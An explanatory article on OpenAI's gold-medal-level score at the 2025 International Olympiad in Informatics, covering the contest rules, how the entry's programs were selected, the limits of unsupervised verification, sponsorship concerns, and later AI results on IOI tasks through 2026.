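# OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics

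## The contest and how OpenAI's system took part

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students. In August 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that a group of its AI models had scored 533.29 out of 600 points on that year's tasks. The score was above the gold-medal cutoff, and only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher.

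The 37th IOI took place in Sucre, Bolivia, from 27 July to 3 August 2025, with students from 84 countries. OpenAI's system competed remotely in an online track for AI systems, which the organisers did not supervise.

### The format and the medals

IOI contestants work alone on two days, with five hours each day to solve three tasks. In a typical task, the contestant writes a C++ program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program must give correct answers for inputs the contestant has not seen, within limits on running time and memory. Each task is worth 100 points, for a total of 600.

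Few contestants solve every task completely, so each task is divided into subtasks with their own constraints and points. A correct program that is too slow for large inputs can still earn the points for small ones. An automatic grader runs every submission on hidden test cases. In most subtasks, the score is the lowest score on any test case, so a single wrong answer forfeits the subtask. The contestant then sees the score for each subtask but never the test data. For an unsolved subtask, the contestant also sees the type of failure on one test case, such as a wrong output or running out of time.

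The 2025 IOI rules allow at most 50 submissions per task, or 150 a day and 300 over the contest. Reports of a "50-submission cap" can be misread as describing a limit on the whole contest. A contestant's score for a task is the sum of their best results on each subtask across all submissions. If one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, and another earns 0 and 40, the contestant gets 70, though each program alone would score 40. This rule helps an entrant that can write thousands of programs, because it can combine points from programs that solve different parts of a task.

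Contestants have one workstation each. They may not use the internet, bring books or notes, or talk to anyone except the staff.

Medals depend on rank, not on a fixed share of the points. Under the IOI regulations, the gold cutoff is the largest score at which at least one twelfth of the contestants receive gold. A quarter must receive gold or silver, and half must receive a medal. One twelfth of the 330 contestants in 2025 is 27.5, so 28 received gold, and the lowest score among them was 438.30. IOI Statistics, the olympiad's archive of results, gives cutoffs of 338.01 for silver and 252.00 for bronze. The cutoffs vary with the difficulty of the tasks and the strength of the field. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) gives a gold cutoff of only 361.12 for 2026. A gold-level score therefore places an entrant level with the top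 twelfth of that year's students.

### From the task statement to the grader

Most public information about OpenAI's set-up comes from two of its researchers. Sheryl Hsu described it in a social media thread in August 2025, and Noam Brown added remarks that appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025).

The system began with an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI had not trained them specifically for this contest. Each model wrote candidate solutions to the same task. Brown said the strongest was the model that had shortly before reached a gold-medal score on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI had found in tests that it was good at programming as well as mathematics, and the team used it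 without modification.

"Without modification" means that OpenAI gave the model no further training for the IOI. The model's general training could still have included many programming problems, which are commonly used to train reasoning models.

During the contest, the models could use a basic terminal, a text interface for giving commands to a computer. A terminal lets a model compile a draft program, run it on small examples and correct it when it fails. The models had no internet access and could not use retrieval, which means looking up documents in a stored collection.

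The grader accepts only 50 submissions for each task, so the system then had to select from the candidates. Another model evaluated them, and a simple heuristic, which OpenAI has not explained, helped decide which ones to submit. An interface then sent the chosen programs to the IOI's grader and retrieved the scores.

OpenAI's entry used several models and a light scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that prompts it, runs its code and chooses which solutions to submit. In this entry, it selected solutions and connected the models to the grader. Summaries of the result often wrongly describe a single model without a scaffold. This mistake probably grew out of a fair comparison with OpenAI's 2024 entry, which relied on a specially trained model and a far more elaborate, handcrafted strategy.

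Even a light scaffold can affect the score considerably. The best evidence comes from *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the chip company NVIDIA ran OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b on the same six tasks. The model wrote 5,000 candidate programs for each subtask, and the researchers compared ways of choosing among them within the limit of 50 submissions per task. Random selection scored 300.10 points, enough for bronze, while their own method, GenCluster, scored 446.75, enough for gold. GenCluster runs all the candidates on test inputs generated by the model, groups programs that produce identical outputs, and has the model compare representatives of the groups in pairs. It then submits programs from the groups with the most wins first. Both methods chose from the same programs,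 so the difference of almost 147 points came from selection alone.

OpenAI's selection step was much simpler, by Brown's account, and it may have contributed less to the result. A stronger model writes a larger share of correct programs, so even a crude selection method will often pick one. Brown thought that by the following year the model alone might do better than any scaffold the team could build. OpenAI has not published a score for its 2025 models without the selection step, so it is unknown how many of the 533.29 points came from that step.

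### The score, task by task

Samadi and colleagues also list OpenAI's score on each task alongside those of the winner, Hengxi Liu, and the highest-scoring silver medalist.

| Task | Day | OpenAI | Winner | Best silver medallist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souvenirs | 1 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Triple Peaks | 1 | 75.29 | 100.00 | 44.83 |
| World Map | 1 | 93.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Festival | 2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 82.00 |
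| Migrations | 2 | 65.00 | 91.23 | 72.89 |
| Obstacles for a Llama | 2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 37.00 |
| Total | | 533.29 | 591.23 | 436.72 |

OpenAI's system solved three tasks completely. It missed 66.71 points, almost 60 of them on Triple Peaks and Migrations. The best silver medallist, who finished just below the gold cutoff, outscored it on World Map and Migrations but fell behind mostly on Obstacles for a Llama, where the system scored 63 points more.

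Most subtasks in the contest are all or nothing, but the rules of IOI's *Triple Peaks* allow a score such as 75.29. The task asks about a row of evenly spaced mountain peaks, each with a whole-number height. Three peaks are "mythical" if their heights match the three distances between them, in any order.

In the row of heights 4, 1, 4, 3, 2, 6, 1, with peaks numbered from 0, peaks 1, 3 and 4 have heights 1, 3 and 2. The distances between them are 2 (peaks 1 and 3), 3 (peaks 1 and 4) and 1 (peaks 3 and 4). These are the same three numbers as the heights, so the triple is mythical. Peaks 0, 2 and 4 are not a mythical triple, because their heights are 4, 4 and 2 while their distances are 2, 4 and 2. The row contains three mythical triples.

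Part I of the task, worth 70 points, is to count the mythical triples in a given row. Its six subtasks are worth 8, 6, 10, 11, 16 and 19 points. The first has at most 100 peaks, so a program can check all 161,700 possible triples. The last has up to 200,000 peaks and more than a thousand trillion triples, too many for any computer to check one by one in the time allowed. A faster program goes through pairs of peaks and works out the few places where the third could be. This is fast enough for 2,000 peaks, but 200,000 peaks form about 20 billion pairs, so full marks require an even faster method.

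Part II turns the problem round. The contestant must build a row of at most *M* peaks that contains at least *K* mythical triples. There are six such subtasks, each worth 5 points, and a row with *T* mythical triples earns

5 × min(1, *T*/*K*).

In the smallest of them, the row may have 20 peaks and the target is 30 triples, so a row with 24 triples earns 5 × 24/30 = 4 points. In the largest, with 200,000 peaks and a target of 12 million triples, a row with 7 million earns about 2.92 points. The fractions in the final score come from this partial credit.

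OpenAI did not publish how its 75.29 points divide between the two parts, but the rules allow only two possibilities. A program that earns the last 19 points of Part I must count correctly in any row of 200,000 peaks, so it can also handle every easier case and earn all 70. Without those 19 points, Part I yields at most 51. The next possible total is 45, which would bring the score to only 75 even with all 30 points from Part II. So the system either earned all 70 counting points and just 5.29 for its constructions, or missed only the hardest counting subtask and earned 24.29 for its constructions. GenCluster scored 87.66 on Triple Peaks, which is possible only with all 70 counting points, although its contest total was about 87 points below OpenAI's.

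OpenAI's system finished 94.99 points above the gold cutoff, slightly less than the value of one task. It would still have won gold by two points, with a total of 440.29, if it had scored nothing on World Map, but a zero on any of the three tasks it solved completely would have reduced its total to 433.29, a silver-medal score. A zero is less likely than it sounds because subtasks give partial credit, and 5.01 points on the failed task would have been enough to keep the gold. A single contest score is not enough to estimate how much the total would vary if the same system attempted the same tasks again.

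Hsu's "sixth" is an unofficial rank, based on where 533.29 points would place among the human contestants, and it is also the basis for the claim that OpenAI reached the 98th percentile. The IOI gave the system neither a place nor a medal. According to the IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), the national delegations confirmed the results of 330 official contestants, and the olympiad's president, Sun Teck Tan, presented the AI competition as a "pioneer project" that the IOI would formalise later. If OpenAI's system had counted as a 331st contestant, there would still have been 28 gold medals, one of them for the system, and barring a tie the student in 28th place would have received silver.

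The best students still scored well above OpenAI's sixth-place system in 2025, with Liu almost 58 points ahead. Ginsburg reports that an NVIDIA system outscored the best human on the 2026 tasks, 535.4 to 498.27.

### Equal limits and unequal resources

OpenAI said its system kept to the contestants' limits of five hours a day and 50 submissions per task. It did not say how many models were in the ensemble, how many candidate solutions they generated, how much computation they used or what the attempt cost. Samadi and colleagues noted the lack of detail in October 2025, when they compared their score with OpenAI's.

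The omission matters because the IOI designed its limits for people. A student works alone for five hours, so the time limit also limits how much thinking they can do. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which may fit years of combined working time into the same five hours. The cap on submissions only partly restrains this, because it limits how many programs reach the grader but not how many the system writes, tests and discards beforehand.

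Test-time compute is the computation a system uses to answer questions, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The NVIDIA experiment gives an idea of how much a system might use. The six tasks have 39 subtasks, and the model wrote up to 5,000 candidate programs for each subtask, or 195,000 in total, of which it could submit at most 300. Writing all the candidates took about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the tournament that ranked them took another 7.3 billion.

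With 50 candidates for each subtask, GenCluster scored 332.27 on average, just short of silver. With 5,000 candidates, the same model under the same submission limit scored 446.75, above the gold cutoff. Ginsburg reports a similar jump for a much smaller NVIDIA model, which went from 291 to 468 points on the 2025 tasks once it could write, evaluate and refine its solutions in repeated rounds. The medal a system earns under the IOI's limits can thus depend as much on the amount of computation as on the model.

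OpenAI's own figures cannot be inferred from these. Its models were stronger than gpt-oss-120b and may have needed far fewer attempts, or the company may have spent more than NVIDIA did to be sure of a good result. If a few dozen attempts at each task were enough, a system of this kind could soon have been cheap to use for everyday programming. If it took hundreds of thousands, the score was closer to a demonstration of what the models could do regardless of cost.

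## What the organisers checked and what rests on OpenAI's word

Only OpenAI knows several facts about the entry, including how much computation it used. The IOI's minutes give the fullest public account of what the organisers checked. Two bodies met in Sucre: the International Committee, a small group that oversees the olympiad, and the General Assembly, where the leaders of the national delegations vote.

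### The on-site and online tracks

AI companies could compete on-site or online. On-site entrants worked at the contest venue, where staff could check, for instance, that their systems had no internet access. OpenAI competed online, and the IOI verified online entrants' participation "only by the honour system", according to the International Committee's minutes from IOI (2025). The organisers thus relied on OpenAI to follow the rules and to report truthfully how it had competed.

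It is unclear how many companies took part. Before the contest began, Tan, the IOI's president, told the committee that one company was competing on site and two remotely. On the evening before the first contest day, he told the General Assembly that four companies were competing remotely, according to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025). Neither set of minutes gives a reason for the difference or the companies' names. More companies may have joined between the two meetings, since the organisers had approached more than six.

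Tan also told the committee that the remote entrants would start an hour into each contest day. Late starts are not unusual for AI systems. Google's remote entry in the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) began ten minutes after the human teams, according to a Google post that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes. An hour's gap matters more because, if OpenAI's system used its full five hours, its last hour came after most students had stopped working and could discuss the tasks. There is no evidence that OpenAI took advantage of this, but the on-site company could not have done so, because it competed under supervision at the same time as the students.

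When the committee first discussed the matter, none of the companies had signed an agreement, and only the on-site entrant had a protocol. The committee settled the terms for the online track after the olympiad had begun.

### The terms for publication

On 28 July, the committee considered draft terms for the companies and raised no concerns about them. The main points were:

- The IOI had to approve any publication of results, but should not withhold approval unreasonably.
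- Companies had to wait until 9 August 2025 at 19:30 Bolivian time, a week after the start of the closing ceremony.
- Published results should not mention any other AI company.
- On-site entrants could say that IOI staff had verified that there was "no meaningful human interaction" and that the system had kept to the students' limits on time and submissions.
- Online entrants had to say that nobody had verified or supervised their participation with regard to human interaction, but that they had kept to the same limits.
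- The IOI asked all entrants to share every human interaction that took place, in as much detail as possible, to help it design future protocols.

The delay was meant to keep attention on the students and to give the IOI and the companies time to agree on wording. The minutes do not show whether the companies accepted the terms.

OpenAI announced its result on 11 August, after the waiting period had ended, and said that its system had competed "without direct supervision from the contest organizers". This disclosed the main weakness of the evidence, but less plainly than the draft terms required. A reader could still think that the organisers had checked the entry indirectly, and the phrase does not mention human help. OpenAI has not published an account of how its staff interacted with the system, although it may have given one to the IOI privately.

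OpenAI also claimed first place among the AI participants, and The Decoder cites Hsu as saying that the system outperformed all the other AI entrants. OpenAI followed the letter of the rule on mentioning other companies by not naming its competitors, but it still compared itself with them. The IOI may have approved this wording, since its approval was one of the conditions, but there is no public record of a decision.

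Outsiders cannot check the claim, because the other entrants' scores, including the on-site company's, do not appear to be public. OpenAI also had few rivals: either two or four across both tracks, and one or three in the online track, according to Tan's two counts. Companies have little reason to announce a weaker result, so the rivals' silence is consistent with OpenAI's claim, but a rival could also have done well and decided not to publish.

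### What a grader's score can establish

The IOI's technical committee built an interface through which AI systems could use the contest's grading software. A score from that software is strong evidence only that the submitted programs earned the points. The software also counts submissions and can record when they arrive, which probably explains why the draft terms allowed even unsupervised entrants to say they had kept to the limits.

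The grader would give a program the same points whether a model wrote it alone, a person corrected it or someone copied it from a leaked solution. A researcher could also help in milder ways, such as restarting a stalled model, giving it more time on a difficult task or choosing between two candidate programs. OpenAI describes the process as automatic, but nobody outside the company watched it.

The score also cannot rule out a leak. The tasks were new to the public, but delegation leaders received them the evening before each contest day to translate them for their students. The organisers told the leaders not to use online AI tools for this and offered a machine translation system with privacy guarantees instead. A leader who ignored the instruction and pasted a task into a chatbot would have sent it to an AI company hours before the contest. This would have made a difference only if the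 text had then reached the competing system, and there is no sign that it did.

The main claims about the entry therefore differ in who could confirm them.

| Claim | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The programs earned 533.29 points | The IOI, from its grading records |
| The system kept to five hours a day and 50 submissions per task | The IOI, from the same records |
| The score beat the gold cutoff and all but five students | Anyone, from the published human results, if the score is correct |
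| The system came first among the AI entrants | The IOI, which has published no AI scores |
| It had no human help and no internet access | Only OpenAI |
| OpenAI did not train the models for this contest | Only OpenAI |
| How many models, candidate programs and chips it used | Only OpenAI, which has not said |

OpenAI is the only public source even for the score. But the IOI could easily have spotted a false figure, and it has not publicly disputed this one.

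On-site supervision would have settled only some of these questions. Staff at the venue can cut off the internet and watch the keyboard, but they cannot tell from a model's behaviour whether a company spent the previous six months training it on olympiad tasks.

### How far to trust the report

There are good reasons to believe that OpenAI's system earned its score. The tasks were new, so the models could not have memorised published solutions, and the grading was automatic, so no judge could favour OpenAI. OpenAI also admitted the lack of supervision, although it could have let readers assume that the result was official.

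Later results are consistent with OpenAI's score. A month after the announcement, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, which would have placed it first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Google's system solved 10 and, according to Google, competed under the organisers' guidance. By October 2026, two newer models had scored 100% on *IOI* (2026), a benchmark run by Vals AI, an outside testing company. The ICPC results are more useful evidence because they come from models of about the same age as the one OpenAI used at the IOI. The 2026 scores show only that such performance became possible within the following year.

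The main reason for caution is that people outside OpenAI could examine very little. The company had a commercial interest in a good result, and it published neither a technical paper nor the models. Other researchers therefore cannot rerun the system to see whether it scores about as well without help.

Outright fabrication seems unlikely, because several employees would have had to keep quiet and the IOI held records that could expose a false score. Small human interventions and very heavy computation are more realistic concerns. They do little to weaken the conclusion that AI models could solve most of these tasks by the summer of 2025, which the ICPC results support independently, but they matter much more to the comparison with students.

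### Sponsorship and the delegates' objections

The AI competition grew out of talks about sponsorship. Tan told the committee that the idea had come up in discussions between him, the treasurer and a member of the technical committee, after the full committee's meeting in March 2025. The rest of the committee had not been involved.

OpenAI was also a sponsor of the olympiad. In his report to the General Assembly, Tan thanked it as one of three new sponsors that the IOI had found after losing a major one. The treasurer told the committee that AI companies were paying "substantial" amounts in connection with the competition, but that the exact figures were part of private agreements. Delegates from Mexico and Canada asked how much the companies were paying but did not get an answer. By February 2026, the IOI's central sponsorship totalled roughly 300,000 euros, according to the IOI's *Minutes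 of 9 February to 13 February Meetings*, but the minutes do not break this down by company.

A separate contest, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, has been more open about its charges. According to IOAI's *AI Model Track*, in 2026 sponsors may enter two models free and other organisations one, and each additional model costs 25,000 euros.

OpenAI was therefore helping to fund the organisation whose contest it had entered. An automatic grader leaves little room for favouritism, and nothing in the minutes suggests there was any. The money could more easily have affected how strictly the IOI supervised companies and policed their announcements. An organisation that needs sponsors may be reluctant to contradict one in public, so the IOI's silence about OpenAI's claims is slightly weaker evidence for them.

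Many delegates learned of the AI contest only after arriving in Sucre, and several were angry, mainly about the lack of transparency. Tan apologised to the General Assembly for the poor communication and called the year an experiment. In a straw poll, a solid majority then said they were "mostly okay" with going ahead the next day, on the understanding that this did not imply support for future AI contests.

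Ben Burton, a committee member and former IOI president, was also worried about publicity. He warned his colleagues about the backlash the International Mathematical Olympiad had faced over AI companies, and hoped that AI would not "chew up the headlines". Australia's delegation asked the committee to enforce its publicity rules strictly, because of claims some companies had made on social media about other competitions. Committee members distinguished between companies trying the tasks after the contest, which they considered inevitable, and AI systems in effect competing at the same time as the students.

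Later in the week, a discussion group voted 32 to 1 in favour of AI contests in another straw poll, but participants pushed very strongly to allow only on-site entries. They also wanted ethical guidelines, rules on publication and IOI control over the public messaging.

The IOI's scientific committee, which is responsible for the tasks, similarly recommended that the IOI officially accept only on-site results from then on. Under that rule, an entry like OpenAI's would not count as an official result. The committee wanted companies to bring their own hardware so that the IOI could monitor them and enforce limits, which would also address the question of computation. It aimed to disturb the human contest as little as possible and to prevent any cheating through human intervention or leaked tasks. It added that AI entries would make extra work for the volunteers and were worthwhile only if they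 benefited the IOI very significantly.

### From Sucre to Tashkent

In February 2026 the International Committee met in Tashkent, Uzbekistan, that year's host city. Tan wanted to hold an AI competition there in a "more proper and formal way" than in Sucre. When he called this the intention, the IOI's secretary pointed out that the committee had not yet agreed to it. The members were cautious but open to the idea and formed a working group. One member stressed that the group would need a clear plan by June. The treasurer was to stay informed because the IOI might charge AI entrants for the extra costs.

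There appears to be no public record of an official AI contest at IOI 2026. The 2026 contest rules contain no provisions for AI entrants, and the schedule summary dated 5 June lists no AI event. Raxmatullayeva (2026) interviewed Tan for *From code to reasoning*, a Euronews report from Tashkent on how AI was changing programming contests, but did not mention an AI competition. The IOI does not seem to have published its minutes from August 2026, which may show that a contest took place or why it did not.

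At least one company, NVIDIA, nevertheless attempted the tasks during the olympiad. It ran its system on the contest's submission platform before the tasks became public, and thanked the IOI for its time and support. Ginsburg calls the run an "unofficial, unsupervised benchmark" and says the system was not an official contestant. Because the run was unsupervised, the claim that nobody helped the system rests on NVIDIA's word, just as the same claim about OpenAI's entry rests on OpenAI's.

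NVIDIA disclosed much more. It described how it trained and adapted its model for the contest, reported using up to 760 of its GB300 chips at once, and cautioned that the comparison with students did not involve equal resources. It also plans to release the model and the software needed to run it. Outsiders could then test whether the system achieves similar scores on its own, though they would need a lot of hardware.

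The Decoder had expected IOI 2026 to be OpenAI's next target, but OpenAI does not appear to have announced a result from it.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gave AI entrants a more formal role that year. Another NVIDIA system took part officially and scored 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold cutoff, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). The olympiad's graders, rather than NVIDIA, marked its proofs.

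## How other AI systems scored on IOI tasks, 2024 to 2026

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its 2025 run, but other teams have described in detail how they attempted IOI tasks, and OpenAI published a full account of its 2024 entry. These runs show how much a score can depend on the model, the number of programs it writes and the method for choosing among them.

The timing of each run also matters because a model's training data may contain older tasks or their solutions, a problem called contamination. A prospective evaluation uses tasks that were not public when the developers trained the model or finalized its set-up.

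### OpenAI's specialised entry in 2024

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, the system the company entered at IOI 2024. OpenAI built it by training o1, its first reasoning model, further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The extra training focused on difficult programming problems and on writing programs in the IOI's format.

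The system attempted the tasks during the olympiad, with ten hours for all six and 50 submissions per task. It followed a strategy that OpenAI's researchers had designed by hand:

1. For each subtask, the model received a version of the task without the other subtasks and wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
2. The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's constraints. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it.
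3. The system ran the candidates on 256 such inputs and put programs with identical outputs into the same cluster.
4. It scored each program with a separately trained scoring function, and took off points for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public examples. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each submission already made from it.
5. It went round the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster for each.

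Clustering saved submissions because two programs that behave identically will almost certainly earn the same points. After a failure, the penalty moved the system to a different cluster. When the system solved an easy subtask whose inputs also appeared in harder ones, it could discard any program that gave different outputs on those inputs. OpenAI tuned the penalties on tasks from earlier olympiads, not on the tasks in this run.

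o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants and far below the gold cutoff of about 360. Fifty random submissions per task would have earned 156 on average, so the elaborate strategy added 57 points.

OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per task and dropped the selection step, which raised the score to 362.14, just above the gold cutoff. The model had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection step had missed many of them. Samadi and colleagues credit o1-ioi with gold at IOI 2024, but it reached a gold score only under this relaxed limit, which no contestant had.

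OpenAI later tried the same tasks with o3, the successor to o1, and scored 395.64 within the normal limit of 50 submissions. This time OpenAI gave the model each whole task, had it write only 1,024 programs per task, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but reliable program and compared that program's outputs with those of its faster solution.

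OpenAI tested o3 on the IOI 2024 tasks months after they became public. It said that the model's training data ended before the contest and that a search of the data had found none of the tasks.

### GenCluster and the 2025 tasks

GenCluster, NVIDIA's method from October 2025, uses the clustering idea from o1-ioi but needs no specially trained model or scoring function. The open-weight (freely downloadable) model gpt-oss-120b both wrote and judged the programs.

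Before clustering, the system dropped the programs that did not compile. It compared the rest on 100 generated inputs, using the same 75% rule for accepting an input. It discarded a cluster if its programs crashed or produced no output on any input.

A tournament ranked the remaining clusters by wins. Each cluster was represented by the program with the longest chain of reasoning behind it, in ten matches against randomly chosen opponents. The model was shown the two programs in random order, because language models can favour an answer based on its position. Submission again began with the hardest subtasks.

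The score of 446.75 was 8.45 points above the gold cutoff. Samadi and colleagues compared several other ways of choosing from the same programs:

| Selection method | Score |
|---|---|
| Programs with the longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random programs | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with the majority | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program for each cluster | 406.49 |
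| Tournament, ranked by average score instead of wins | 441.11 |
| GenCluster | 446.75 |

Majority voting works well for many mathematics problems because correct answers match while wrong ones vary. It added little for gpt-oss-120b, probably because correct programs were rare on the hard subtasks and many wrong programs shared the same mistake. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning did worse than choosing at random, although a very similar rule had been enough for o3 to reach a gold-level score on the 2024 problems. Such a simple rule can work when a model often writes good programs, but gpt-oss-120b wrote them less often, so its system needed a more extensive search.

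Between 50 and 5,000 candidate programs per subtask, each tenfold increase added about 57 points on average. Scores would have risen faster with unlimited submissions. In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the 50 top-ranked clusters, but each task allows only 50 submissions, which its subtasks have to share.

Contamination is unlikely to explain the result, because OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days after the olympiad ended. But the method may have been tuned to these tasks, since the researchers compared its variants on the same six tasks they used for the final score. They also had only one run with 5,000 candidates. The 8.45-point margin could easily disappear on new tasks or in a second run on the same ones.

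### Nemotron-Cascade 2

By March 2026 a much smaller model had reached the gold cutoff. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Only 3 billion are active at a time, so the model takes little computation to run. It scored 439.28 on the 2025 tasks, less than one point above the cutoff.

GenCluster generated all its candidate programs before submitting any, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 worked in rounds. In each round, it generated 40 programs for a subtask from a prompt that included the grader's verdicts on earlier submissions and ideas from other subtasks it had solved or nearly solved. This let it use feedback from failed submissions in later attempts, as students do during the contest.

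Yang and colleagues give the budget as at most 2,000 generations, where one generation is one complete attempt at writing a program. This limit applies to each subtask and consists of 50 rounds of 40 programs, so the model could write up to 78,000 programs over 39 subtasks. The researchers also report that the model could have scored 507.66 points with 5,000 generations. If that limit is also per subtask, the maximum is 195,000 programs, the same as GenCluster's.

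The researchers state that the system followed the IOI's official rules, but their description of the method omits the number of submissions per round. The omission matters because the olympiad's limit of 50 submissions applies to a whole task. Fifty rounds on each of several subtasks would exceed that limit even with one submission per round.

The system's scores were uneven across tasks. It earned full marks on World Map and Festival and 88.53 on Triple Peaks, where OpenAI's 2025 entry had earned 75.29. It earned 39 on Souvenirs, which both OpenAI's entry and GenCluster solved completely, as did the best silver medallist.

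*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, by Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, reports a later test in which the same model had a single attempt at each of the 2025 tasks. The model scored 37.2%, or about 223 points, which is below bronze. So about half of its gold-level score came from repeated attempts and feedback.

### A live run on the 2026 tasks

NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC outscored every student during IOI 2026 and finished 174 points above the gold cutoff. The top student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27 points (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026).

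The model has 550 billion parameters, and NVIDIA trained it specifically for programming contests. In that respect it resembles o1-ioi more than OpenAI's 2025 entry. Its training material included solutions written by GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model from another developer.

NVIDIA calls the search method GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a task and the system submits ten of them. To keep the submissions varied, the system first chooses ten programs as centres, each time taking the program least similar to those already chosen. It then assigns every other program to the nearest centre and submits the most promising program from each group. The grader returns a score for each subtask. The model then receives the best score so far on every subtask, along with three earlier programs, and tries again. Five rounds of ten submissions use up the limit of 50.

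For the live run, NVIDIA raised the last round to 1,000 programs and ranked them by running them on generated inputs, much as GenCluster does. This brought the total to 1,800 programs per task, or 10,800 for the contest, compared with up to 195,000 for GenCluster. The model saw all of a task's subtasks at once, so it didn't have to write separate programs for each.

Even with hundreds of chips, NVIDIA had to trade accuracy for speed to fit this into five hours a day. It stored the model's parameters at lower precision, which made the model 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 tasks from 59.4% to 52.8%. The company judged that more attempts by a slightly worse model would earn more points.

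After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the 2026 tasks. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, which is rare evidence of how much such a system's score varies between runs. Every run scored far above the gold cutoff, but the lowest fell just short of Xu's score. The live result lies within this range, so it is unclear whether the special adaptations helped.

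NVIDIA scored 535.4 on the 2026 tasks and OpenAI scored 533.29 on the 2025 tasks, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The best student scored 591.23 in 2025, and nobody came close to that in 2026. NVIDIA's margin over the gold cutoff was almost twice as large as OpenAI's.

### Single models in a common test

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced its own result on the 2026 tasks, but Vals AI, the outside testing company, has run both companies' models on those tasks without large-scale sampling.

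Vals AI published its first IOI leaderboard on 11 August 2025, the day OpenAI announced its gold-level score. According to Vals AI's *Updates* (2025), no model earned a medal on either the 2024 or the 2025 tasks, and xAI's Grok 4 came first. The launch note gives no score for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released days earlier. In September, GPT-5 Codex, a version for programmers, scored 9.8% and became the first model Vals AI had seen solve a whole task.

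OpenAI's contest entry used stronger, unreleased models and many attempts, but Vals AI's test probably also understated what public models could do. Ficek and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a single attempt at the 2025 tasks, and it scored 40.7%, about eight points below bronze. In *LiveOIBench*, a benchmark built from recent informatics olympiads, GPT-5 was the best of 34 models and on average beat most human contestants, though not the top medallists. A model that strong should score well above 10% on IOI tasks.

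Vals AI has since replaced the test. The second version covers 18 tasks from three olympiads, including the 2026 one. Each model works as an agent that can write files, compile programs and run its own tests over many steps. It has no internet access and submits one final program without seeing any score. The first version had a tool that let models check their score as they worked. Vals AI says results from the two versions are not comparable, so the rise from 9.8% to the latest scores does not measure progress.

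Scores within the second version are safer to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model from February 2026, scored 51.83%. On 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place with 100%. A perfect average requires a perfect score every year, so both models earned all 600 points on the 2026 tasks, over 100 more than the best student.

Vals AI lists an average cost of $5.31 and an average time of 24 minutes per test for Gemini 4 Argon, and $6.50 and 32 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. If each test is one task, as seems likely, all 18 tasks cost about $96 for Gemini 4 Argon and $117 for GPT-6 Astra.

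Such scores still depend on letting the model work through the problem. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* tested GPT-5.5 on several older IOI tasks in October 2026.

In this 2026 paper, the model ran at medium reasoning effort and had one attempt at writing each program, which it could not test. It scored below the average contestant on every task except Prisoner Challenge, from the 2022 olympiad, where it still scored below the gold medallists.

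### How much of a score comes from the model

The separate effects of training and repeated attempts are clearest for Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, the small NVIDIA model. Ficek and colleagues trained it for contests, which raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 tasks from 130 to 291 points, a gain of 161. Five rounds of GenCorrect, which uses repeated attempts with selection and feedback, added another 177 points, bringing the score to 468.

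More sampling does not always make up for a weak model. Samadi and colleagues gave four open-weight models 5,000 attempts at each subtask and counted the best result, as if submissions were unlimited. Only gpt-oss-120b reached the gold cutoff. The other three wrote too few good programs to reach it, regardless of how their submissions were selected.

Sampling also adds less as models improve. Ficek and colleagues tested ten models with a single attempt, and the best, GLM-5.2, scored 66%, or 396 points, enough for silver without any search. Sampling could not improve the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at all. OpenAI's 2025 entry lies somewhere between these cases, but nobody outside the company can say where without its single-attempt scores.

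### Tests on published tasks

After an olympiad, the tasks, official solutions and discussions appear online, where AI companies collect training data. A model trained on a solution may reproduce it without being able to solve a similar new task. Developers can search their data for the tasks, as OpenAI did for o3, but a search can miss translations or paraphrases. Ficek and colleagues removed the 2025 tasks from NVIDIA's training problems, but the tasks could still have influenced the example solutions if the models that wrote those solutions had been trained on them.

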